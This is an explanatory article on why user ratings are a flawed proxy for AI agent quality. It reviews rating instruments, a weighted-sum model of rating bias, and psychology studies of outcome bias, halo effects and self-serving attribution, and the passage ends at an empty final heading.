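# User ratings as a measure of AI agent quality

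## What a user rating is supposed to measure

A user rating is a judgement of an AI agent by the person who has used it. The agent may be any AI system that advises, talks with or acts for a person during a task, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a robot. Developers and researchers collect ratings on numbered scales, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by having people choose between two agents. They usually ask for a post hoc rating, which the user gives after the interaction, knowing how the task turned out. They then average the answers and treat the average as a measure of the agent's quality.

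That last step can go wrong even if every user answers honestly. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes two imaginary graduate students, equally able and motivated, who write literature reviews with the help of the same fallible agent. Both receive the same advice. By chance, one follows the good recommendations and ignores the bad ones, while the other chooses wrongly. The first student gets a higher grade and will probably also give the agent a higher rating.

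Neither student is necessarily foolish, since a bad grade is some evidence of bad advice. Gurney and colleagues accept that a perfectly rational user would give more credit to an agent whose better work had produced a better result. But these two students received identical advice, so the difference between their ratings contains no information about the agent. Anyone who treats the ratings as a measure of the agent assumes that users rely only on relevant information, and usually nobody has checked that assumption.

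### Performance, outcome and experience

In the students' case, a single rating combines three quantities. Agent performance is how well the agent did its part of the task, judged by a standard that does not depend on the user's opinion. For the literature agent, it might be the share of recommended papers that were relevant. Task outcome is the result of the task, in this case the grade, which depends on the agent, the student and luck. User experience is how easy, tiring, comfortable or fun the interaction felt.

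Outcomes and agent performance are easy to confuse because both can be scored with an answer key. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of an assistant that offers help unprompted, sensibly separates three measures: participants' correct answers to multiple-choice questions, their workload on a standard questionnaire, and whether the system seemed to act in the user's interest. But the number of correct answers depends on both the participant and the assistant, so a strong participant can score well with poor help.

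Whether a rating is the right measure depends on the question. If the question is whether the user was satisfied, a rating measures that directly. In *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety*, Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009) argued that a factory arm can be judged by counting the pieces it processes, but a service robot built to entertain succeeds if its users are satisfied, which no sensor inside the robot can detect. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, likewise treats feedback from real users as the ground truth.

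If the question is whether the agent was good, the same rating becomes a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used a browser extension to help them write replies to hateful posts. A writer can be pleased with a reply that changes nobody's mind, and the paper interprets the participants' quality ratings as proxies, not as measures of real-world effectiveness.

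A rating also depends on when the user is asked. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites, with a language model playing the user and rating its satisfaction from 1 to 5, first when the agent delivers its work and again after a check of the site. In one group of cases, the simulated user had asked only for a draft, or had asked to review the work first, and the agent stopped there. At delivery, 62% of these users judged the task done. After the check showed an unchanged site, satisfaction fell to 1.86. The agent had stopped where it should have, so the later rating was a worse measure of its performance, even though it was based on more information. Real people might remember what they had asked for, but the problem can arise even when they do. A later rating tends to reflect more of the outcome, and whether that makes it a better measure of the agent depends on how much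 of the outcome the agent caused.

### The instruments

Most questionnaires consist of Likert items, statements that a respondent rates on a fixed scale of agreement. Gurney and colleagues used a typical questionnaire to have users rate a simulated robot that gave safety advice during a search mission. It derives from an inventory that Mayer and Davis developed in the 1990s to measure employees' trust in their managers. Its three scales cover ability (13 items, such as "The robot is capable of performing its tasks"), benevolence (five items, such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare"), and integrity (three items, such as "Sound principles seem to guide the robot's behavior"). Users answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the answers within each scale.

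The items differ in how closely they relate to agent performance. One ability item concerns the accuracy of the robot's camera, which an engineer could check. One benevolence item concerns whether the user feels important to the robot, which is mostly a matter of the user's feelings. When adapting the inventory from managers to robots, the researchers dropped items about justice and fairness because those items made no sense for this robot. They acknowledge that the changed inventory needs to be validated again.

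The Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues assembled for rating robots, use pairs of opposite words with a five-point scale between them. This format may reduce people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Five pairs measure perceived intelligence: incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent and foolish/sensible. In three studies, Cronbach's alpha for these pairs, which measures how closely the items in a scale move together, was between 0.75 and 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.7.

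Five answers can move together because they all reflect one general impression of the robot, so a respectable alpha is weaker support than it may look. *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of robot questionnaires, reports that expert reviewers gave the instrument 23% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. They credited the reliability figures but found no reported test of validity, meaning whether the scale measures what it is meant to measure. Bartneck and colleagues themselves advised developers to use the scores to compare versions of a robot and not to read them as absolute values.

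Other questionnaires measure the user's experience rather than the agent's abilities. The counterspeech researchers used the short User Experience Questionnaire, which has eight word pairs scored from −3 to 3. Four pairs cover how well the system supported the task, and the other four cover how stimulating and novel it was.

Thumbs up or down takes a second where a questionnaire takes minutes. Arena (2026), a website where the public tries out AI models, has an Agent Mode for longer jobs such as building a website or researching a topic. Users see approve and disapprove buttons on every turn, and Arena takes the last click in a task as the verdict on it. The company calls the resulting figure "Task Completion". The name suggests an outcome, but the figure records how often users confirm that the task is done, which makes it a user rating. (Arena combines it with other signals, one of which,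 recovery from failed commands, comes from the session logs and needs no opinion from the user.)

The third instrument is pairwise choice. On most of Arena's leaderboards, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then gives each AI model a strength score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On a numbered scale, a harsh user might give a 5 to an answer that a generous user would give a 7, but in a pairwise choice both can still pick the same answer. However, the choice doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms, because one answer wins even when both are wrong.

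### The case for asking users

Ratings cost little to collect from people who are already using the product. Arena counted 160,480 Agent Mode tasks in one seven-day period, and each was a chance to collect a rating for almost nothing. Researchers who have to recruit raters lose this saving. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025), a survey of agents built on language models, lists the expense and delay of recruiting people among the main drawbacks of human evaluation.

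A better reason to ask users, given in the same survey, is that human judgement is most useful for qualities such as helpfulness, where a metric is hard to define or test data are scarce. A wedding speech or a plan for a difficult conversation has no answer key, and the person who has to use it may be the best judge available.

Effort and comfort are also hard to measure without ratings. Skin conductivity and heart rate show that a user is aroused, but as Bartneck and colleagues point out, they cannot distinguish anger from joy. People may not use an accurate agent if they find it exhausting, and that alone gives a team deciding whether to deploy an agent a reason to care about ratings.

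*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test people and AI systems working together. It answers the objection that good collaboration is too subjective to measure by pointing to validated questionnaires from psychology and human-computer interaction. It says these can reliably measure satisfaction, mental load and trust, and that researchers should combine them with objective task outcomes. This is a sound claim about users' experience. The paper classes satisfaction and trust as human-centred outcomes, separate from the accuracy and usefulness of the work. Its task measures describe how the person and the AI system perform together, so they do not isolate the agent's contribution, for which the paper keeps standalone tests of AI systems.

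A user rating has to be validated as a measure of something specific, such as the user's approval or the agent's success at the task. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people read 150 transcripts of customer-service agents dealing with simulated customers. The readers agreed well with one another about how satisfactory the conversations were. Yet the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating did not help predict success. These readers were judging other people's conversations, and a real customer would presumably notice if a refund never arrived. Still, the result shows that a rating can be consistent and measure approval accurately without measuring success.

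In other settings, user ratings can track task completion closely. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of AI models that people talk to by voice, reports a correlation of 0.87 between the share of checkable task steps completed and users' overall satisfaction. The paper attributes the cases where the two diverged to how natural and responsive the conversation was and how much effort it seemed to take.

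### A rating as a weighted sum

A simple model helps in working out when the proxy will hold. Suppose that a rating is a sum of several influences, each with its own weight:

rating = baseline + *a* × performance + *b* × outcome + *c* × style + user's leaning + noise

Style covers charm, length, formatting and tone. The user's leaning is whatever they would bring to rating any agent, such as generosity with high marks or a dislike of machines. Noise is everything else, including mood and misclicks. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more favourably when it happens to turn out well, increases *b*. The halo effect, in which a pleasant manner affects judgements of unrelated traits such as accuracy, increases *c*. Self-serving attribution, taking credit for success and blaming something else for failure, increases *b* for users whose own choices led to poor results.

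Now take a version with only two influences, each scored from 0 to 1:

rating = 2 + 3 × performance + 1 × charm

Agent A has a performance of 0.8 and a charm of 0.2, so its average rating is 2 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 4.6. Agent B has a performance of 0.7 and a charm of 0.8, so its average rating is 2 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 4.9. B gets the higher rating despite performing worse, even though users in this example give performance three times the weight of charm. A's lead in performance adds 0.3 points to its rating, while B's lead in charm adds 0.6. With that gap in charm, A would have to lead by more than 0.2 in performance to get the higher rating. Ratings are therefore most likely to mislead when the agents are close in performance, which is also when people most want help choosing between them.

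Collecting more ratings does not solve this. Random error pushes individual ratings up or down without any pattern, and averaging shrinks it in proportion to the square root of the number of raters. Systematic error pushes one agent's ratings in the same direction every time, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose individual ratings in the example scatter around each agent's true average with a standard deviation of one point. With ten raters per agent, A, the better agent, comes out ahead by luck about one time in four. With a hundred raters per agent, that happens about one time in sixty, so the larger study, though more precise, is more likely to pick the wrong agent. The claim in Arena's *FAQ* that more votes make its leaderboard "more reliable and representative" holds only for random error.

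The same influence can be random in one study and systematic in another. If users get their agents at random, as in Arena's Agent Mode, each agent gets a similar mix of generous and harsh users, and their leanings average out. With enough students, the kind of luck that affected the two students averages out too. If one agent gets harder tasks, however, its users have worse outcomes and its ratings drop for a reason unrelated to its performance. Task difficulty is then a confound, something other than agent performance that differs between the cases compared and also affects the ratings. Random assignment removes that confound but not the effect of charm, because charm is a trait of the agent itself and affects its ratings whichever users it gets.

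In practice, users give some weight to style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model fitted to Arena's pairwise votes. Length had the largest effect, and controlling for style changed the ranking of AI models. In a follow-up on tone, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses are observational, so some of the apparent effect of style may be due to substance. For example, a longer answer may also be more complete.

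Researchers used weighted sums of this kind long before chatbots, though for a different purpose. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) wanted a single score for telephone-style agents that, for example, looked up train times. They proposed using regression to find how strongly task success and the drawbacks of the dialogue, such as repeated corrections, predict user satisfaction, and then taking the weighted sum as the agent's "performance". In their invented data, agent A, which confirms every detail, conveys the right information more often than agent B (0.83 against 0.66 on a scale corrected for chance), but its users are less satisfied (2 against 3.5). The regression gives corrections about twice the weight of success, and B scores higher. Ranking B first is reasonable if the goal is to satisfy users, but a passenger who needs the right train should prefer A.

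Walker and colleagues also warned that a plain sum might be too simple. Charm could matter a lot when the work is adequate and not at all when it is plainly broken, and a sum with fixed weights cannot represent that. Weights fitted to one group of users also may not apply to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a PARADISE model fitted to novices' ratings failed to predict experienced users' scores.

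## Laboratory studies of outcome bias and halo effects

Psychologists studied outcome bias and halo effects in people's judgements of one another long before users rated AI agents. They usually keep a decision or trait the same, change something that should not matter, and measure how much the judgement changes. Most of these experiments concern doctors, gamblers and lecturers, so they are better evidence that the errors exist than of how large they are in ratings of AI agents.

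### One decision, two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The researchers reminded the students to evaluate the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable).

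Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the average gap was 0.70. The design may have reduced the effect, because every student saw both outcomes of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. In 46% of the pairs, the student gave both versions the same rating.

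Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The researchers also tested outcome bias with a roulette wheel instead of surgery. In the surgery experiment, students may have doubted that the description included everything the physician knew, and taken a death as a sign that the physician had missed something. In the roulette experiment, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when it paid off and −6.5 when it did not. The outcome of the rejected option also affected ratings. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Doubts about the description are a poor explanation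 for these differences, because nobody has private knowledge about a fair roulette wheel.

Users usually rate the adviser rather than a single piece of advice. Baron and Hershey also asked 29 students to predict a physician's future competence as a decision-maker, from 0 for the least competent in the United States to 100 for the most competent. The students knew that the physician neither performed the operation nor chose who did. Even after the researchers removed the answers of students who thought outcomes were relevant to competence, physicians scored 3.4 points higher after good outcomes. The difference was small, and 62% of the paired ratings were identical, though again each student saw both endings.

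Their last experiment comes closest to handing a task to an agent. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate would pick a deck of cards for them both, and that each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In two of the four conditions, the classmate picked the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, and either won both times or lost both times. The losing classmate made the better decision, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch, whereas a red card suggests that the deck holds plenty of red cards and is a reason to stay with it.

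After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing. About half of the students did not change their minds, so outcome bias is an average tendency that not everyone shares.

Baron and Hershey offer several explanations. People may misapply the generally useful rule that bad results come from bad decisions. Some seem to treat luck as a lasting trait, like the participant who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". People may also pay more attention to arguments that the outcome seems to confirm, so the 8% risk seems more important after a death. Baron and Hershey tested this last explanation by asking students how important each argument was, and found support for it in some sets of cases but not others.

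### Larger replications

The original experiment had only twenty students, too few for a good estimate of the effect's size. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) tested the bypass case with 692 people online. Each saw only one ending and had to answer questions about the story correctly before rating the decision. The stated risk of death was always 8%. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The gap for the physician was 1.36 points, compared with a gap of 0.90 in the original experiment. This is consistent with the suspicion that the students' ratings differed less because they saw both endings.

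Unlike the students, these participants generally said that outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 in every group, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Most of them were therefore following their own standard when they used the outcome, although they answered this question after giving their rating and may have been defending it. Only 44 people answered below the midpoint, and among them the decision still scored 0.75 points higher after success.

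In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a still larger replication as part of a survey of 2,058 Americans. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average after success and 0.88 after failure. However, the two versions also gave different risks. People who read that the operation succeeded also read that 8% of patients die from it, while those who read that the patient died were given a figure of 2%.

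The two cases differed in risk as well as outcome, which makes the test stricter than if only the outcome had changed. The physician whose patient died had accepted a smaller risk for the same benefit and so had made the better decision. Anyone judging by the odds alone would have rated that physician higher. The difference in risk therefore cannot explain the gap of 0.78 points, and it may well have reduced it.

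About four weeks later the same people answered again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. Everyone saw the same version as before, so this second result shows that the judgements are fairly stable but is of little value as an independent replication. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists outcome bias among the effects that are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

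Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer for each participant based on that person's other survey responses. The simulated participants approved of the operation regardless of its outcome. Researchers who use a model to simulate users could therefore miss outcome bias that real users would show, though a newer model might behave differently.

### When an outcome is evidence

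Baron and Hershey accept that judging a decision by its result is reasonable when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. Users of AI agents are often in the judge's position and may have no way to check a recommendation, so they should not ignore outcomes.

Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be good, in which case its tasks succeed 90% of the time, or poor, in which case they succeed 60% of the time. A user completes one task and knows nothing else about the agent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the agent is good:

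after a success: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

after a failure: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%

A user who gives a lower rating after a failure is therefore reasoning correctly. A failure should also change the rating more than a success would, because a success was already likely and so provides less new information. Before the task, the user should expect the agent to succeed 75% of the time. That estimate should rise to 78% after a success and fall to 66% after a failure.

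A single task can still mislead, because one in ten users of a good agent will see it fail and reasonably conclude that it is probably poor. Ten tasks give much stronger evidence, since nine successes raise the probability that the agent is good to 91% and six lower it to 4%.

This assumes that the outcome adds something to what the user already knows. Suppose the user has checked the advice and found it sound, and that sound advice fails 5% of the time whoever gives it. The soundness of the advice is evidence in the agent's favour, and a later failure does not weaken that evidence, because failure was equally likely with a good or a poor agent and the 5% cancels out of Bayes' rule. Baron and Hershey designed their cases this way by telling the students everything relevant that the physician knew.

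A failure that occurs because the user ignored correct advice is not a reason to lower the agent's rating. If a navigation agent recommends the clear road and the driver takes the blocked one, the driver's choice caused the late arrival. Sometimes a failure should even raise the rating. In a task with two possible answers, a user who rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong has learned that the advice was right.

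Real users usually have partial knowledge of the advice, so it is reasonable for them to give some weight to outcomes. The experiments suggest that they give outcomes too much weight, but a rating alone does not show how much of that weight is excess. Even sound inference from outcomes leaves ratings confounded by factors such as task difficulty, because users often cannot tell how hard their task was.

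### Trust after each success or failure

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tracked people's trust in a computer aid over repeated trials. Seventy-five participants viewed a long series of pictures and then completed 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial, they picked which of two pictures had appeared earlier, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid by marking a point on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

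Participants chose between only two pictures, so they could tell from feedback on their final answer whether the aid had been right. After wrong advice, their own result still affected how accurate they thought the aid was, although it should not have affected that judgment any further. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points when they gave up a correct answer to follow the aid, and by 3.7 points when they kept their correct answer despite the same error by the aid.

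After correct advice, the final result made no clear difference to trust, which rose by 1.9 points when participants switched to the right answer and by 1.6 points when they stuck to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues suggest that self-serving attribution may have masked the effect, but the simpler reading is that they found outcome bias in only one of the two cases they tested.

Even the effect after wrong advice is weaker evidence than the surgery experiments provide, because Baron and Hershey chose the outcome of each decision, while here the participants' own answers determined which trials ended well. People who gave up a correct answer to follow the aid may have trusted it more to begin with and so had more trust to lose. They also had a legitimate reason to trust it less, since following it had led them to a wrong answer. That reason is relevant if trust means willingness to rely on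 the aid, but much less so if the score is supposed to measure the aid's accuracy.

Trust also rose more after correct advice when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Yang and colleagues treat this as a bias too, because the aid had performed equally well. People understandably value help more when they need it, and a correct answer to a question the user found hard may be better evidence of ability. A rating can therefore depend on the user's own skill even when the user judges sensibly.

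In matched comparisons, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as correct advice. Another paper by the same group calls this pattern a negativity bias, but a stronger reaction to failure is not necessarily an error. In the worked example above, a perfectly rational user's expectation falls by nine points after a failure and rises by three after a success. A trust score is not a probability, so the matching three-to-one ratio may be a coincidence.

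The scores also came to track the aid's reliability. After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. Despite outcome bias, the average scores ranked the three versions correctly. Users had unusually good conditions for judging reliability, with many similar tasks and immediate feedback that revealed every error. Someone who asks an agent for career advice may wait years for feedback and never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

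### Halo effects in ratings of people

Unlike outcome bias, which concerns what happens after a decision, a halo effect can arise before the agent has done anything useful. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in a 1920 paper on ratings of military officers and other employees. He wrote that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" (quoted in CiteOriginal, a collection of source quotations). They seemed to form a general opinion of a man and let it influence every score.

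Thorndike's evidence for the halo effect was that ratings of different traits correlated too strongly. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with his ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The correlation with physique is the most suspicious, since it is hard to believe that intelligence and physique are so closely related.

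However, intelligent officers might really be better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that positive correlations between trait ratings do not demonstrate a halo, because the ratings may be accurate. Differences in taste can also produce a correlation. If one student admires hearty, muscular men and another admires witty, lean ones, each may rate the men they admire high on both personality and looks without either judgement having influenced the other.

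The same problem arises with AI agents. An agent that users rate as both friendly and accurate may really be both, perhaps because the same developer worked hard on each. One remedy is to measure the traits independently. If agents' accuracy on a test correlated at 0.2 with their friendliness as scored by outside judges, but users' ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.6, a halo effect would be a likely reason for the difference. The other is to run an experiment that changes only one of the traits.

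Nisbett and Wilson tested the halo effect with 118 students and a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a fairly pronounced accent. The lecturer recorded two interviews of about seven minutes each. He was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students in one, and cold in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Each student watched one version and rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale. The average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

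The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was evenly divided on his accent, and the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it.

He might have smiled more when playing the warm role, so the researchers showed the videos without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions, which fairly well rules out smiling as the explanation. The silent videos could not show whether he had softened his accent, so the accent result depends on the assumption that he had not.

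The raters did not notice the influence. The researchers asked some of them whether how much they liked the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. A separate group answered the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold lecturer said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Most continued to deny the influence in interviews afterwards. An evaluator therefore learns little by asking users whether an agent's charm swayed them.

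"Appealing" and "irritating" are matters of taste, though, and a halo effect on judgments of taste is less worrying than one on judgments of quality. Other experiments tested judgments closer to quality. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 study by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay a higher mark when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. In *She just doesn't look like a philosopher*, Forgas (2011) cites an experiment in which teachers gave the same compositions higher grades under popular names such as David than under unusual ones such as Elmer. In another, students judged the same guest lecturer to be taller when he was introduced as a high-status academic.

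In all of these studies, raters could see the essay or the lecturer they were judging. Users of an AI agent often have less information, because they cannot tell whether a medical or legal answer is correct. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo, in which people fill in what they don't know from their general impression, from a strong one, which changes their judgement of what they can see for themselves. A weak halo is enough to distort ratings of accuracy. Inferring accuracy from friendliness would be reasonable if friendly agents were usually more accurate, which experiments on warm and flattering models can test.

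### A random award from an AI manager

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) studied how people rate a machine after it has made a decision about them. Participants worked together in an online game to identify a robber. They expected an AI manager to assess their play and award the best player a £0.50 bonus, but the winner was picked at random. Before the game and again after hearing the decision, participants rated the manager's fairness, trustworthiness, competence, leadership and quality as a teammate, as well as their willingness to work with it.

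In the first experiment, with 1,157 people, a sentence introduced the manager either as a strong and confident problem-solver or as one that sometimes struggles with complex problems. The award affected perceived competence far more than this description did, accounting for 6.4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 0.6% for the description. The second experiment, with 1,348 people, replaced the sentence with a picture of a face that looked either more or less competent. The award accounted for 5.9% and the face for 0.3%. People thought better of the manager after favourable decisions and worse after unfavourable ones.

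The comparison slightly favors the award, which involved money, while the description was brief and mild. The effect also differs somewhat from the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey studied. Their physician made one decision, which then turned out well or badly, whereas here the manager's decision was itself the good or bad news. A player who solved the puzzle and won nothing had some reason to doubt the manager's competence, because the player didn't know the choice was random. Still, as with the two graduate students, the gap between winners' and losers' ratings came from luck.

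The award also explained a similar share of the variation in all six ratings, between 4.6% and 7.5% in the first experiment, as we would expect from a halo effect. Losing a bonus might be a reason to doubt a manager's fairness, but it has less to do with whether the manager would make a good teammate. The participants seem to have formed one general opinion of the manager and based all six ratings on it, much as Thorndike's judge did with his cadets.

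Han and colleagues conclude that describing the manager as competent softened the reaction to an unfavourable decision, but the evidence for this is thin. The description significantly affected all six ratings among losers and only one among winners. However, there were about twice as many losers, so small effects were easier to detect among them. A direct test found no significant difference between the description's effects on losers and winners.

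In the second experiment, participants who saw the manager's face as feminine rated the manager as more competent and trustworthy than those who saw it as masculine. The face may have produced a halo effect. But the researchers classified the faces by each participant's own impression, which they collected at the end, so participants who had come to like the manager may have seen its face differently, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did with the lecturer. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the manager's gender through words such as "she" and "he", and gender had no significant overall effect on any rating.

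## Studies of who gets credit and blame when people work with machines

Users of an AI agent usually affect the result, unlike the players in Han and colleagues' game, who could not affect the random award. Users write the request, decide which advice to follow and often do much of the work themselves, so they have to judge how much of the result they caused. Self-serving attribution can bias that judgement. Unlike outcome bias, it can arise only when the person judging took part in the task.

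The standard reference is Miller and Ross's 1975 review, *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, which was more sceptical than many of the papers that cite it. Miller and Ross found some evidence that people claim credit for success, but very little that they deflect blame for failure. They also doubted the usual explanation, that people are protecting their self-esteem. They suggested that people may instead expect to succeed, so a success looks like the result of their own plan, while a failure seems to need an outside cause.

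An accountant who files a wrong tax return with the help of a new agent, after years without a mistake, has good reason to suspect the agent, whether or not pride is at stake. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, conclude that this kind of reasoning and the wish to protect one's pride often work together.

### The effect on ratings

Suppose that an agent gives the right advice in 80 of 100 tasks. In 70 of these, users follow the advice and succeed. In the other ten, they ignore it and fail. The remaining 20 tasks fail because the advice was wrong. Each user starts from a rating of 4, adds 2 points for a success that the agent caused, subtracts 2 for a failure that it caused, and changes nothing for a mistake of their own. The average rating is

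(70 × 6 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 5.0

Now suppose that users are self-serving. They give the agent credit for only half of each success, adding 1 point instead of 2, and they blame it for their own mistakes:

(70 × 5 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 4.1

Withheld credit accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9 points lost because successes are much more common here than user mistakes. For an agent that usually works, withheld credit could therefore lower ratings more than scapegoating does. Miller and Ross also found better support for this half of the bias.

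A weaker agent that is right in only 60 tasks, with users again ignoring good advice in ten of them, would get 4.2 from fair users and 3.5 from self-serving ones. If both agents have self-serving users, the better agent still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.6. If only the better agent's users are self-serving, it scores 4.1 and the weaker agent scores 4.2. The bias is therefore most likely to mislead a comparison when something about one agent changes how its users divide credit and blame.

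Marketing research suggests that judgements of credit and blame affect ratings. In *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, Bendapudi and Leone found that customers' satisfaction with a firm differed according to whether they had helped to produce the product or service, even when the outcome was identical. Gurney and colleagues similarly suggested that users of their simulated robot may have blamed it for the results of their own choices.

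The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. A user making this error would call a coding agent incompetent when it failed because someone had given it outdated files. The error can also make an agent that succeeds at an easy job look more capable than it is, whereas a self-serving user would give it too little credit for the same success. A bystander can also make the fundamental attribution error, even though they have no mistake of their own to excuse.

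### Experiments with computers, apps and robots

Moon and Nass applied the psychology of credit and blame to computer users in *Are computers scapegoats?* (1998), which later researchers cite for the claim that people blame computers for their own mistakes. Moon studied online shopping in *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003). According to a student's summary in the blog post *Buying boards (self-serving bias)* (2008), shoppers felt responsible for purchases that turned out well and blamed the computer for those that went badly. Moon's main interest was self-disclosure, and the bias weakened when shoppers had first told the computer personal things about themselves. If that holds for AI agents, an agent that asks about the user's life could get better ratings than an equally capable one that doesn't.

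Tests with software agents gave less support to the scapegoat idea. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (Serenko and Cocosila, 2004) asked 30 students to imagine working with Microsoft's animated Office assistants, such as the paper clip. In two of the four stories, the student went to the help menu and the assistant either found the right information or didn't. In the other two, the assistant popped up with a tip that was either useful or distracting. The students rated who was responsible for the result on a scale from 1 (the agent) to 7 (themselves).

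With the help menu, participants took 0.40 points more responsibility for failure than for success, the opposite of a self-serving pattern. With the tips, they took 0.27 points more for success. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 30 people. When asked to name a single cause, 75% credited the agent for the useful tip. After the bad tip, 52% blamed the agent's poor help and another 28% complained that it was annoying. When the agent interrupted, it therefore got nearly as much credit for doing well as blame for doing badly.

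*Are interface agents scapegoats?* (Serenko, 2007) describes a follow-up experiment with 202 Microsoft Office users, which again found no general self-serving bias. The more autonomous the assistant was, the more users blamed it for failures and credited it for successes.

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a real treasure hunt with a phone app that helped them find their way. When the students returned, the researchers told each of them, at random, that they had ranked either 1st or 68th out of 74. The paper tested for self-serving attribution, though it presents its hypothesis as a case of the fundamental attribution error. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they attributed their result to the app or to themselves, though the difference in attribution to themselves came close (p = 0.06).

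That is weak evidence against the bias, because only a large effect would have been detectable in such a small group and the questions measured credit indirectly. For example, the question about the app was whether it had "deliberately acted in the given way". The difference in satisfaction was clearer, with winners averaging 5.95 out of 7 and losers 4.31. An outcome can apparently change how satisfied users feel without clearly changing whom they hold responsible, perhaps by putting them in a good or bad mood.

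The self-serving pattern did appear in *When the robot criticizes you*, an experiment in which a robot taught 63 people a physical movement and then gave them a good, neutral or bad verdict, chosen at random. People tended to take the credit when the robot praised them, but to dismiss criticism and blame the robot. Because the verdicts were random, some of the people it criticised had presumably done well and were right to dismiss the criticism. Being criticised by the robot also gave people a reason to resent it that users of a spreadsheet assistant don't have.

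### When people blame themselves

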